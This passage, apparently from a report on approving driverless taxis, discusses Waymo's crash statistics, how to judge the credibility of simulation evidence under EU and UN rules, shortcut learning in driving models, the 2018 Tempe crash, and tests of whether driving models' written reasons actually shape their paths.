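Both comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark, so they are evidence of fewer casualties overall but don't show that the cars match a competent and careful driver.

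### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is twice the national death rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance and had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

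At the human rate, a fleet would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If it had been involved in only two, the 95% upper limit on the expected number would be 6.3, so the assessor couldn't rule out the human rate. Waymo's large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, provided its remaining crashes are not unusually deadly.

The evidence on new cities is encouraging but limited. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes in all five areas, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, so its performance has carried over to new cities several times. But none of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway lane closures that led California to restrict Waymo. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies, so the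 example applicant can't use them as evidence for its own system.

Waymo also pools the miles driven on different software releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each release. Pooling gives a good estimate of the service's safety so far but could hide a bad release. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of crashes with serious injuries over 20 million miles is 0.22. For a release ten times as dangerous, it would be 2.2, and there would still be an 11% chance of seeing none.

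Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving an assessor should require after such a change. Suppose a system has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed under its strong prior, and then receives an update or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change makes it no more dangerous, the old miles count in full and it needs no new ones. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The applicant's fleet would take four and a half months to drive even the 19 million miles, and its developers would probably have released another version by then.

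## Judging evidence from simulation

Ten thousand computers, each simulating a taxi at normal speed, could cover 19 million miles in just over four days, while the example applicant's fleet needs four and a half months to drive that far. But simulated miles are evidence only if the simulated taxi behaves as the real one would, and engineers can check that only by comparing the simulation with real driving.

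An assessor most wants simulation for situations that the test cars never met, but there are no recordings of those situations to check it against. Engineers can compare a simulated pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus with the 40 real cases in the applicant's logs, but they can't check a simulated street collapse this way because the logs don't contain a real one.

The assessor therefore has to decide how far to trust a simulation in conditions where engineers have not compared it with reality. Its *validated range* is the set of conditions in which they have made that comparison and found the simulation close enough. Its *credibility* is how far an assessor can rely on its results for a stated purpose.

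### Working through a credibility assessment

The European Commission's 2022 rules list what a manufacturer must show about its toolchain, the set of simulation programs that produce its evidence. Guidance from the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains how to show it. Much of the guidance comes from a framework NASA developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

The assessment starts with *purpose and scope*. A purpose such as "to show that the taxi stops for pedestrians beside buses at up to 50 km/h" is specific enough to determine which parts of the simulation must be accurate, whereas "to demonstrate safety in the city" is too vague. The JRC also bases the amount of evidence required on how heavily the approval relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong result could do. The drafters of the UN guidance considered several ways to carry out this criticality analysis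 but agreed on none. In August they proposed leaving it out and relying on guidelines from 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

Under *management of models and data*, the manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain that produced evidence, trace each result to its version, and document the data used for validation. It must also explain why it trusts the competence of its simulation staff, and the authority may not substitute its own judgement on this point. An assessor can test the record-keeping by picking one simulated bus scenario and asking for a rerun. The EU rules require even models with random elements to be exactly repeatable, so a different result means there is an error in the records or the software.

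*Verification* means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, regardless of how well those equations describe the real world. For example, a simulator that updates positions every 0.1 seconds moves a taxi travelling at 80 km/h forward 2.2 m at a time, so it may place a collision in the wrong spot. Engineers can halve the time step repeatedly until the answer stops changing. The EU rules also require a search for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.

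*Validation* compares simulation results with track and road data. The manufacturer must justify its choice of measures and acceptable error. The JRC recommends validating a model on different scenarios from those used to tune it. If engineers adjust the tyre grip until the simulated stopping distances match 20 track runs, the match on those runs is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

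*Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis* is used to identify which inputs affect the result most and how much errors in them could change it. In the bus scenario, the taxi's 18 m stopping distance assumes braking at 5 m/s². If the true value could be 10% lower, the taxi may need 19.3 m. So even if a simulated taxi stops just short of a pedestrian 18.5 m away, a real one might not. The EU rules require safety margins that reflect this uncertainty, so the applicant should count a test as passed only if the pedestrian is at least 19.3 m away.

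The assessment ends by setting an "envelope", the European Commission's term for the limits within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain as evidence. The JRC describes scoring systems that can summarise the findings, but an average can hide a low score. In one system with six categories, a toolchain that scores 0 in validation and the maximum of 3 in the other five still averages 2.5.

The EU requires validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulation toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This seems close to impossible to show by testing alone, because the comparisons are all made inside that scope. The manufacturer also needs a reason to believe that the same physical processes are at work outside it.

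### What the UN rules require

The UN rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, summarises the draft. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe their toolchains, including scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk but prescribes no level of fidelity.

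According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed on 10 June, two weeks before the vote on the global technical regulation, put the duty to document each toolchain's scope and limitations in its own paragraph. Documented limits help the assessor more than a general assurance of quality would, because the assessor can compare them with the list of simulated tests. For example, if the documentation limits the tyre model to dry and damp roads but the safety case cites a simulated flood, the assessor can identify the gap without running any tests.

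According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. Guidance that the European Commission proposed in April would also let authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). The EU's 2022 rules, however, do not allow approval based on simulation alone, and they require the authority to carry out or witness a minimum set of track and road tests.

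An applicant may also cite ISO guidelines for qualifying virtual test environments. These cover the environment as a whole and exclude the validation of individual sensor and vehicle models, so following them doesn't show that a particular tyre or camera model is right.

### Measuring the gap

None of these rules sets a maximum acceptable error. The JRC considers it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every combination of simulator and purpose. London adds that accuracy depends on how engineers configure a simulator, which makes toolchains very hard to compare. An industry group at the standards organisation ASAM is working on common measures.

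Suppliers' public accounts are of limited help. London reports that rFpro validated its fog and cloud against theoretical data, and its camera model against both theory and experiments, but gives no error figures. Comparing a model with theory also can't reveal a mistake in the theory. The assessor will have to get measurements from the applicant.

The simplest way to check a simulation is to run the same scenarios on a track and compare the outcomes. Suppose the applicant picks 30 of its 50,000 simulated bus scenarios at random, repeats them on a track with a dummy pedestrian, and gets the same outcome every time. By the 3/n rule for test miles, the simulation could still be wrong in up to about 10% of the scenarios, or 5,000. The most serious errors are scenarios that the system passes in simulation but that would end in a collision on the road, so the applicant should choose more of its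 track tests from simulated near misses and report those results separately.

Statistical tests can also mislead. The JRC describes a common approach that assumes the model is accurate and rejects it only if the data contradict this. Suppose a simulation predicts a stopping distance of 36 m, while real runs average 40 m with a standard deviation of 3 m. After three runs, the test statistic is (40 − 36) × √3/3 ≈ 2.3, well below the 4.3 needed to reject the model. After twelve runs with the same average and standard deviation, it is 4.6 and the threshold is only 2.2. The model therefore passes after three runs but fails after twelve, although its 10% error is unchanged, which gives the applicant a reason to test less. A better test would require the applicant to show that the error is smaller than a limit set beforehand.

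### Vehicle dynamics and the flooded road

Engineers validate a vehicle model by driving set manoeuvres on a track, such as braking with different pedal positions or turning the wheel suddenly, and comparing the recorded motion with the simulated motion. For a single value such as peak deceleration, they can use the percentage error. For a whole curve they often use a correlation, which can miss a serious error. If the simulated taxi always brakes twice as hard as the real one, the two curves have a perfect correlation of 1. The Sprague–Geers measure, which the JRC also describes, calculates errors in size and timing separately, and would give a size error of 100% in this case.

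Even a good measure of a model's accuracy applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose the applicant's braking model is within 5% of the measured distances on dry and damp asphalt, and the applicant then uses it for a street under standing water. Its engineers have no data for standing water, so they enter the deceleration they use for wet roads, 5 m/s². On the real street, the tyres ride up on the water above 50 km/h, and the taxi slows at only 2 m/s². Below 50 km/h, the tyres touch the asphalt again and the taxi slows at 5 m/s².

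| Road surface | Simulated braking distance from 80 km/h | Real distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 30 m | 31 m | 3% |
| Damp | 39 m | 38 m | 3% |
| Standing water | 49 m | 95 m | 48% |

If the applicant adds its 5% as a safety margin, it will expect the taxi to stop within 52 m, but at 52 m the real taxi is still travelling at about 61 km/h.

The 5% figure correctly measures how well the model describes tyres that touch the road, but it does not cover tyres that float. A quick check might also have missed the problem, because at 40 km/h the simulated and real taxis both brake in about 12 m through the same water. The validated range has to be stated for combinations of speed and water depth, because separate lists of tested speeds and surfaces would make untested combinations look covered.

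The applicant could close this gap with braking tests at several water depths and speeds. It could also switch to a tyre model that calculates how water lifts the tyre. The JRC gives its highest rating to models with a sound physical basis and its lowest to models that only fit measured data, because the latter have little or no ability to extrapolate. Still, a physical model extrapolates well only if its builders included the process that matters.

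### Sensors

The simplest sensor models copy the list of nearby objects from the simulator's own records and remove any that are hidden or out of range. A taxi tested this way never overlooks a visible pedestrian, so the results don't show how well it detects people. More detailed models add missed and false detections, and the most detailed calculate how light or radar waves travel through the scene. The JRC recommends the most detailed models wherever perception is critical.

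Engineers can validate a sensor model directly by comparing its output with a real recording of the same scene. One method divides the surroundings into cells and counts how many the simulated and real sensors mark the same way, as occupied or free. A 50 m square contains 10,000 half-metre cells. If the simulated laser scanner misses a pedestrian who fills four cells but is right everywhere else, 99.96% of the cells still match.

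They can also run the taxi's perception software on both sets of data and compare the objects it finds. A common measure is the area where an object's simulated and real outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For a car 4.5 m long, an outline shifted half a metre lengthwise scores 4.0/5.0, or 0.8. The score is the same whether the error puts the car too near, which makes the taxi brake early, or too far away, which makes the taxi brake late. An assessor should ask for the direction of the errors as well as the score.

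Weather makes evidence from simulation harder to judge. A camera model that passes in clear weather may not reproduce spray from a truck or a drop of water on the lens. For lane detection, the JRC suggests measuring the contrast between the marking and the road, and separately varying the marking, the road surface and anything between them and the camera, such as fog or rain.

### Other road users

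Under the EU rules, a manufacturer may need to validate its models of how road users interact, but the JRC's worked examples cover sensors, lanes and vehicles. Human behaviour is at least as hard to simulate as these, and it determines the outcome of many traffic scenes.

One way to validate simulated drivers is to compare the distribution of their behavior with that of real drivers. Suppose that 70% of drivers in the applicant's logs let a merging taxi in within two seconds, while 85% do in the simulation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, is then at least 0.15. Because the simulated drivers yield too readily, a taxi that pushes its way into traffic will look safer than it is.

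A small difference can be just as misleading. If one real driver in 1,000 speeds up to block the taxi and the simulation leaves such drivers out, the measure may change by only 0.001. The applicant should therefore compare rare, dangerous behaviour separately. The source of the data also matters because people may treat an empty taxi differently from a car with a driver in it.

### The driving software in the loop

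The software under test should be the version that will drive the taxis, but the simulation may run it on ordinary computers. The simulator can then pause the virtual traffic until the software has decided what to do, whereas real traffic keeps moving. If a crowded junction slows the taxi's own computer by 0.2 seconds, a taxi at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 m before it reacts. Engineers can find such delays by connecting the real computer, or a whole vehicle, to the simulation.

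The JRC suggests validating the complete toolchain in three steps. Engineers first make the simulated vehicle follow a recorded route and compare the simulated and real sensor data. They then compare the objects that the perception software detects. Finally, they let the driving software control the simulated vehicle and compare its decisions, such as when it starts to brake. If the detected objects matched but the braking differs, they know to look for the error in the stages after object detection.

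When the driving software controls the simulated car, small differences from the real drive grow. A simulated taxi that detects a cyclist 0.3 seconds late may wait behind the cyclist where the real taxi overtook, and from then on the two drives have little in common. Engineers can no longer usefully compare them second by second, so they have to compare how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

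End-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, are harder to judge from simulation because they can't be tested from a list of objects. Every result therefore depends on the quality of the simulated sensor data. In October, Japan listed reproducibility problems among the concerns that the UN rules may have to address for these systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

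### From replayed logs to learned worlds

A log replay feeds recorded sensor data to new software. Because the data are real, replay is a good test of perception, but nothing in the recording responds to the taxi. If the old software drove on and the new software brakes, the recorded car behind keeps coming at its original speed and may pass through the taxi. The replay can show that the new software would brake, but not what would have happened next.

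Reconstructed scenes let engineers move the taxi along a different path from the one it drove. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recordings. The picture degrades if the new path is too far from the original, because the cameras never recorded some surfaces, such as the far side of a parked van.

A learned world model is a neural network that fills in what the cameras missed. It generates what the sensors would detect next, given the scene so far and the taxi's actions. Waymo (2026) presented such a model, built on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the taxi's path, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a change in words, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into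 a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. In its announcement, Waymo calls the model highly realistic but doesn't report any measurements of its realism or how the driving software performed in the generated flood. Two months later, one of Waymo's cars failed to stop for a flooded road, the incident described in its recall filing. The incident shows that a company can have a way to generate a hazard and still put cars on the road that mishandle it, though it doesn't show that the generated flood was unrealistic.

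### Whether a generated event is evidence

Waymo argues that simulating such events creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, since the software can be tested on rare situations before it encounters them on the road. This is reasonable because the real driving software makes the decisions, even though the scene is artificial. If the taxi drives at a generated elephant, something in its software allowed that. The model that generates the scene was also trained on far more varied video than any fleet could record, so its elephant is probably better than one an engineer would build by hand. For many rare events, the alternative is no test at all.

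The case for treating generated events only as a source of hypotheses starts with the lack of real data to compare them with. Waymo says the model can create situations its fleet never observed. The laser-scanner data for those situations are extrapolated from video, with an unknown error. By the JRC's standards, a network that has learned how scenes usually look, without explicit physics, ranks near the bottom for extrapolation. A flood it generates may look right but have the wrong depth, reflections or effect on the tyres. It is also unknown how often a generated event would happen on real roads, so a thousand passed tests can't be converted into a rate of harm.

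Much of this disagreement is about an error that developers could measure. Suppose the applicant's cars have recorded 50 horses. Its engineers could train a world model without those recordings, have it generate horses, and compare the two sets. If the taxi typically detects real horses at 62 m and generated ones at 71 m, the simulation overstates detection distance by about 15%. Repeating this with other rare objects would give the assessor some idea of the error to expect for an elephant. It would be less informative about a collapsing street, where the unknown is how the event unfolds.

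Until an applicant has such measurements, a pass in a generated scene is weak evidence, since the taxi may have succeeded only because the scene was easier than reality. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the taxi also stops when engineers vary the animal's size, outline and reflectivity well beyond what is plausible, because the result then depends less on any one detail being right. A failure is still worth investigating even if the scene is somewhat unrealistic, because engineers can look for the same weakness on a track.

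### How much to accept

Inside the validated range, an assessor can let simulation replace most of the physical tests that the law doesn't require. For the example applicant's braking model, that range is dry and damp asphalt at the tested speeds, with margins for the measured error. Every part of the toolchain that affects the result must be validated for the simulated conditions. If the applicant validated the braking model on damp roads but the camera model only in daylight, a simulated bus stop on a damp evening is outside the range. The assessor should also choose some simulated cases and have the applicant repeat them on a track.

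Simulation results just outside the validated range deserve partial credit if the applicant can explain why the same physical processes should still apply. Suppose its tests covered water up to 0.5 mm deep and it wants to simulate 1 mm. It should write down the predicted braking distances before measuring a few of them. If the error has grown from 3% to 8%, the applicant needs a larger margin at 1 mm and can't assume that margin will be enough at 2 mm. If the error hasn't grown, the new tests extend the validated range, at least for the speeds they included.

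Far outside the range, no number of simulated passes should count towards approval. Simulation can still find failures, and the applicant should have to follow up each one. For positive evidence, the applicant needs behaviour it can test without accurately simulating the rare event. For instance, it can't validate its simulation for every flood, but it could program its taxis to stay out of water whose depth they can't determine, and test that on a track with a shallow pool.

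## What predictable behaviour shows about understanding

Suppose the example applicant's taxis stop at the shallow pool on the test track 50 times out of 50. They may stop because they can't determine how deep the water is, or because they detect the pool's painted edge. Both explanations fit the track results, but a taxi that relies on the painted edge will drive into a flooded street, which has no such edge.

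After those 50 runs, an assessor can predict what a taxi will do at the pool. *Predictability* is how well an assessor can do this for a described situation. *Understanding* here means behaving correctly because of the features that make the behaviour correct, so that it stays correct when other features change. This definition does not involve consciousness, and a system can have understanding for floods but lack it for police hand signals.

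A taxi that stops for every red octagon is highly predictable. An assessor who knows this rule can even predict that the taxi will mistakenly stop in fast traffic behind a lorry carrying stop signs. A taxi can also understand a situation without being very predictable. In the street undermined by a leaking water main, it might stop, turn round or call for remote assistance when the resident waves. The assessor may be unable to predict which, but each response is right if the taxi makes it because of the warning.

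Predictability helps other road users and makes a system easier to test. But an assessor can predict behaviour only in situations that somebody has described, and most unseen situations have not been described.

### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on good test results alone has three premises:

1. When a system behaves correctly in a test, something causes it to.
2. Only some of those causes will still produce correct behaviour in new situations.
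3. If a right cause and a wrong cause occur together in every test, the results can't show which one the system relies on.

If all three are true, passing such tests doesn't show that the system will behave correctly once the two causes come apart.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for software, though it suggests a single cause, and a learned model may combine hundreds of cues. A model can rely mostly on the right features and partly on wrong ones, so understanding comes in degrees. The cause of the behaviour may also have nothing to do with the scene. For example, a taxi that never exceeds 15 km/h would pass many pedestrian tests without detecting anybody.

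Premise 2 is true, but it matters less if the wrong cause is reliable. Bus stop signs usually mark places where people step into the road, so a taxi that slows down because of the sign will be right to do so on most streets. Human drivers use such cues too. However, untested situations differ by definition from the tested ones, and nobody knows in advance which cues will be unreliable in them.

Premise 3 is easiest to see with the bus. Suppose one taxi slows because a large vehicle hides the kerb, and another slows because there is a bus stop sign. They behave identically whenever a bus stands at its stop:

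| | Large vehicle hides the kerb | Kerb is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Bus stop sign | Both taxis slow | Only the taxi that relies on the sign slows |
| No sign | Only the taxi that relies on the hidden kerb slows | Neither slows |

The applicant's 400,000 passes of a stopped bus all belong in the top left cell. Twenty million miles of ordinary driving should also fill the other cells, since vans park everywhere and bus stops are often empty. This is a good reason to value varied driving, but an overall score can hide failures in the less common cases. If the logs include only 200 passes of a parked van that hides the kerb, a taxi that handles every bus correctly and every van incorrectly still scores 99.95%.

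### Learned shortcuts

Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a wrong cause that a model has picked up in training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an early account of the problem. Imitation learning trains a model to copy what human experts did in recorded situations. The paper describes a hypothetical car whose camera can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a model can match the recordings closely by braking when the light is on, but on the road it would never begin to brake.

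The car is an illustration, and the experiments themselves used simple control tasks and Atari games. Some models received the normal input, and others also received the previous action, for example as a number in the corner of the screen. Both groups could predict an expert's actions almost without error on recordings held back from training. But when the models had to act for themselves, those given the previous action needed far more training data to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the expert better than the other models did but played worse.

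Repeating the last action scores so well because a car's action rarely changes. If a car makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute for three seconds, its action changes only twice in 600 decisions, so a model that always repeats the last action is right about 99.7% of the time.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading cue by hand. However, the problem also arises without an added cue, because a record of recent motion shows what the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

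Chance can also determine whether a model learns a shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

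None of these models drove a car, but the result matters for approval. If an applicant retrains its software on the same data and gets the same test score, the new version may still rely on different cues. An assessor could have the applicant train several copies with different random numbers and run the same stress tests on each. Where the copies behave differently, the training data did not determine the behaviour, and the submitted copy may have behaved well by chance.

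Driving models have changed a great deal since these papers from 2019 and 2020, but recent work still finds shortcuts. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that imitation-trained systems do well when engineers compare their plans with recordings, but often do much worse when their own decisions move the car. Its improved method had a success rate of 48.6% on a demanding simulated test, higher than the systems it was compared with.

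*Driving on Memory* (2026) compares a driving model that has cameras with one that has none. On 87 simulated scenarios along 12 mostly straight routes, the model without cameras scored 32.2% and the model with cameras 36.4%. If a model without cameras can score almost as well as one with them, the test is poor evidence that a system responds to other road users. In another simulator, the gap was much larger once the models controlled the car, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. These are research models, and the results don't transfer directly to commercial taxis. However, an assessor could have any applicant run its tests with the cameras switched off and report the score.

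### The Tempe crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system did:

| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
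|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
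| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the system discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label, so it never identified her steady movement towards the car's lane. It also was not programmed to assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement only if it had continually labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

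Once the system recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and lists Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

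An engineer who knew these rules could have predicted that the system would struggle with any object whose label kept changing. The system's behaviour was predictable to that extent, but it predicted an object's path from its label when it should have used the object's movement. An object's label usually fits how it moves, since most things labelled as vehicles do drive along their lane. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the weakness was still there. It came from design decisions, so systems can lack understanding without having learned a shortcut.

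Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the same crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is good evidence about this crash, but an assessor would want to test other cases with unstable labels, such as somebody pushing a wheelchair or carrying a mattress, to find out whether the changes work there too.

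### Changing one feature at a time

An assessor can distinguish right causes of the taxi's behaviour from wrong ones by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same. For the bus, this means testing a parked van with no sign and a sign with no vehicle. The assessor needs some changes that should alter what the taxi does and some that should not, because a taxi that never reacts would pass every test in which it should ignore the change.

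Suppose the applicant simulates 200 bus scenarios twice, once with the sign and once without it:

| | Passes without the sign | Fails without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the sign | 180 | 14 |
| Fails with the sign | 2 | 4 |

Only the 16 scenarios in which the result changed are evidence of whether the sign matters. If the sign didn't matter, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. So the taxi probably relies on the sign to some extent, although it passes 91% of the scenarios without the sign.

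*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) studies driving robustness factor by factor. It uses a similar design, with the same routes and random seeds for every model, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, an applicant that tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm.

Engineers can also alter the car's measurements of itself. *CausalVAD* (2026) adds noise to the car's speed reading to test how much a model relies on the car's current motion instead of the traffic around it.

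These tests come closest to the definition of understanding, and they are easy to run in simulation. Their main weakness is that somebody has to think of the feature to test, as nobody would have tested the painted edge of the pool without first suspecting it. Edited scenes can also contain clues to the answer, for example if an engineer erases a car from an image but leaves the red glow of its tail lights on the road.

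### Holding out a family of situations or a city

In a held-out test, the developer keeps a whole family of situations, such as everything involving animals, out of training and development, and then tests the finished system on it. This doesn't require anyone to guess what shortcut the system may have learned.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) applies this idea in the simulator CARLA. Its 200 routes include 17 new types of scenario, with changes to appearance, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. Each new route has a familiar counterpart, so a drop in performance shows the effect of the new element rather than of a harder road. A driving program with full knowledge of the simulated scene checks that each scenario is solvable. Tests of seven recent driving models found strong shortcut learning and a lack of fallback behaviour.

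A held-out city is probably the most natural version for the example applicant. The applicant could train its system without data from one district, or drive in a neighbouring city that its developers have never used. Waymo's good record in five areas is related but weaker evidence, because the company could adapt its software to each area before carrying passengers there.

The number of families limits the conclusion more than the number of test runs does. If the taxis cope with 18 of 20 held-out families, the estimated chance that they will cope with the next one is 90%, with a 95% lower limit of about 72%. These figures assume that the 20 families are a random sample of those the taxis will meet. But testers can hold out only families they have thought of, and the taxis may do worse with others.

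There are two further problems. A model that its makers first trained on a vast collection of internet videos may have learned about animals there, so the family was never really held out. The applicant will also want to put the animal data back before launch, and by D'Amour and colleagues' results the retrained model may behave differently. The test is then evidence about the applicant's training method, and the assessor still has to test the version that will carry passengers. (Authorities can also hold out tests of their own by keeping them secret, a matter for the section on auditing.)

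### Inspecting the model

Engineers can look inside the model for the cause of its behaviour instead of inferring it from the behaviour alone. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to work out from the model's internal values whether, for example, a pedestrian is present. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it when it plans a path. To find out whether it does, engineers have to change the internal values and see whether the path changes.

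Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, studied SparseDrive, a planner that keeps a separate internal entry for each object it detects. They removed one entry at a time and measured how far the planned path moved. They then compared each object's influence on the path with a score for whether the object could physically matter, based mainly on its position relative to the car's path and the time to a possible collision.

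On average, objects that could matter had 9.5 times as much influence on the path as objects that couldn't. But in individual frames, the most influential irrelevant object moved the path as much as a real cause did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the usual error scores by less than 0.1 m, so they would not have revealed the problem.

The method works on a finished model without retraining it, and it can find a shortcut that nobody suspected. But somebody still has to define what is relevant. The resident who waves from the kerb is standing still outside the taxi's path, so the physical score would be close to zero. If a taxi slowed down because of that resident, the audit would count the response as a fault, and the proposed remedy would remove the resident from the plan.

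Inspection also depends on how the model is built. For example, an assessor can remove the model's entry for a pedestrian only if it has one. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out that learned models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, which no engineer can follow directly. For now, internal evidence is better for finding problems than for showing that there are none.

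### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". An assessor can learn from this text why a taxi stopped only if the text caused the model to choose that path. But the model may produce both the text and the path from the camera images, without either affecting the other. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some systems are built this way, and others can learn to plan a path directly from the images and ignore the text.

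Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models. They changed a model's explanation, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", kept the images the same, and measured how far the path moved. Because a model might react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the models steered to the side they had stated when their explanations were not altered. The table gives results for three of the models because the fourth stated a direction too rarely to support a conclusion.

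| Model and dataset | Steered to the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 19% |

AutoVLA nearly always did what it had written, yet rewriting the text had little effect. Its explanations are therefore fairly good predictions of the path but a minor cause of it. In the Alpamayo models, made by Nvidia, the text had more influence, but the stated side was no better than a coin toss as a guide to where the car went. (Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended, so a small nudge on a bend could count as a contradiction.)

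They also erased the object given as the reason in a model's explanation from the images. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that a model whose reasons determine its actions must produce consistent explanations, but that consistent explanations don't prove the reasons had any effect. Software that compares the model's explanation with the car's path during a drive, the subject of *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), can therefore catch contradictions but can't certify that the stated reasons determined the path.

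Better explanations may still improve driving. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent. In artificial scenes with rare events, its response to the relevant changes was 1.6 times as large as a leading model's.

An assessor should give written reasons little weight unless the applicant has run editing tests like these on the submitted version. Even if the tests show a strong effect, the assessor also needs evidence that the reasons are right, because a taxi that follows its written reasons will also follow wrong ones.

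### End-to-end systems and Japan's proposal

The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash second by second because Uber's system recorded a label and a predicted path for each object. An end-to-end system uses a single learned model and may have no such intermediate steps to record. Investigators might know what the cameras recorded and what the car did, but not which feature of the scene caused the car to do it.

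Japan raised this problem in a proposal to the UN drafting group on 2 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce. But it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to trace the causes of accidents. Japan suggests first identifying the issues, then discussing them, including whether such systems need their own requirements, and finally considering amendments to the rules. In the meantime, assessors have no special requirements to apply to end-to-end systems.

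Later that month, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's organisation and its processes for data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this is meant to avoid special AI tests and repeat approval of model updates. Good processes would help, but D'Amour and colleagues' 50 models came from the same process and still behaved differently in stress tests. Anyone who wants to skip approval of an update should at least have to repeat the controlled-change tests on it.

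### The view that only outcomes matter

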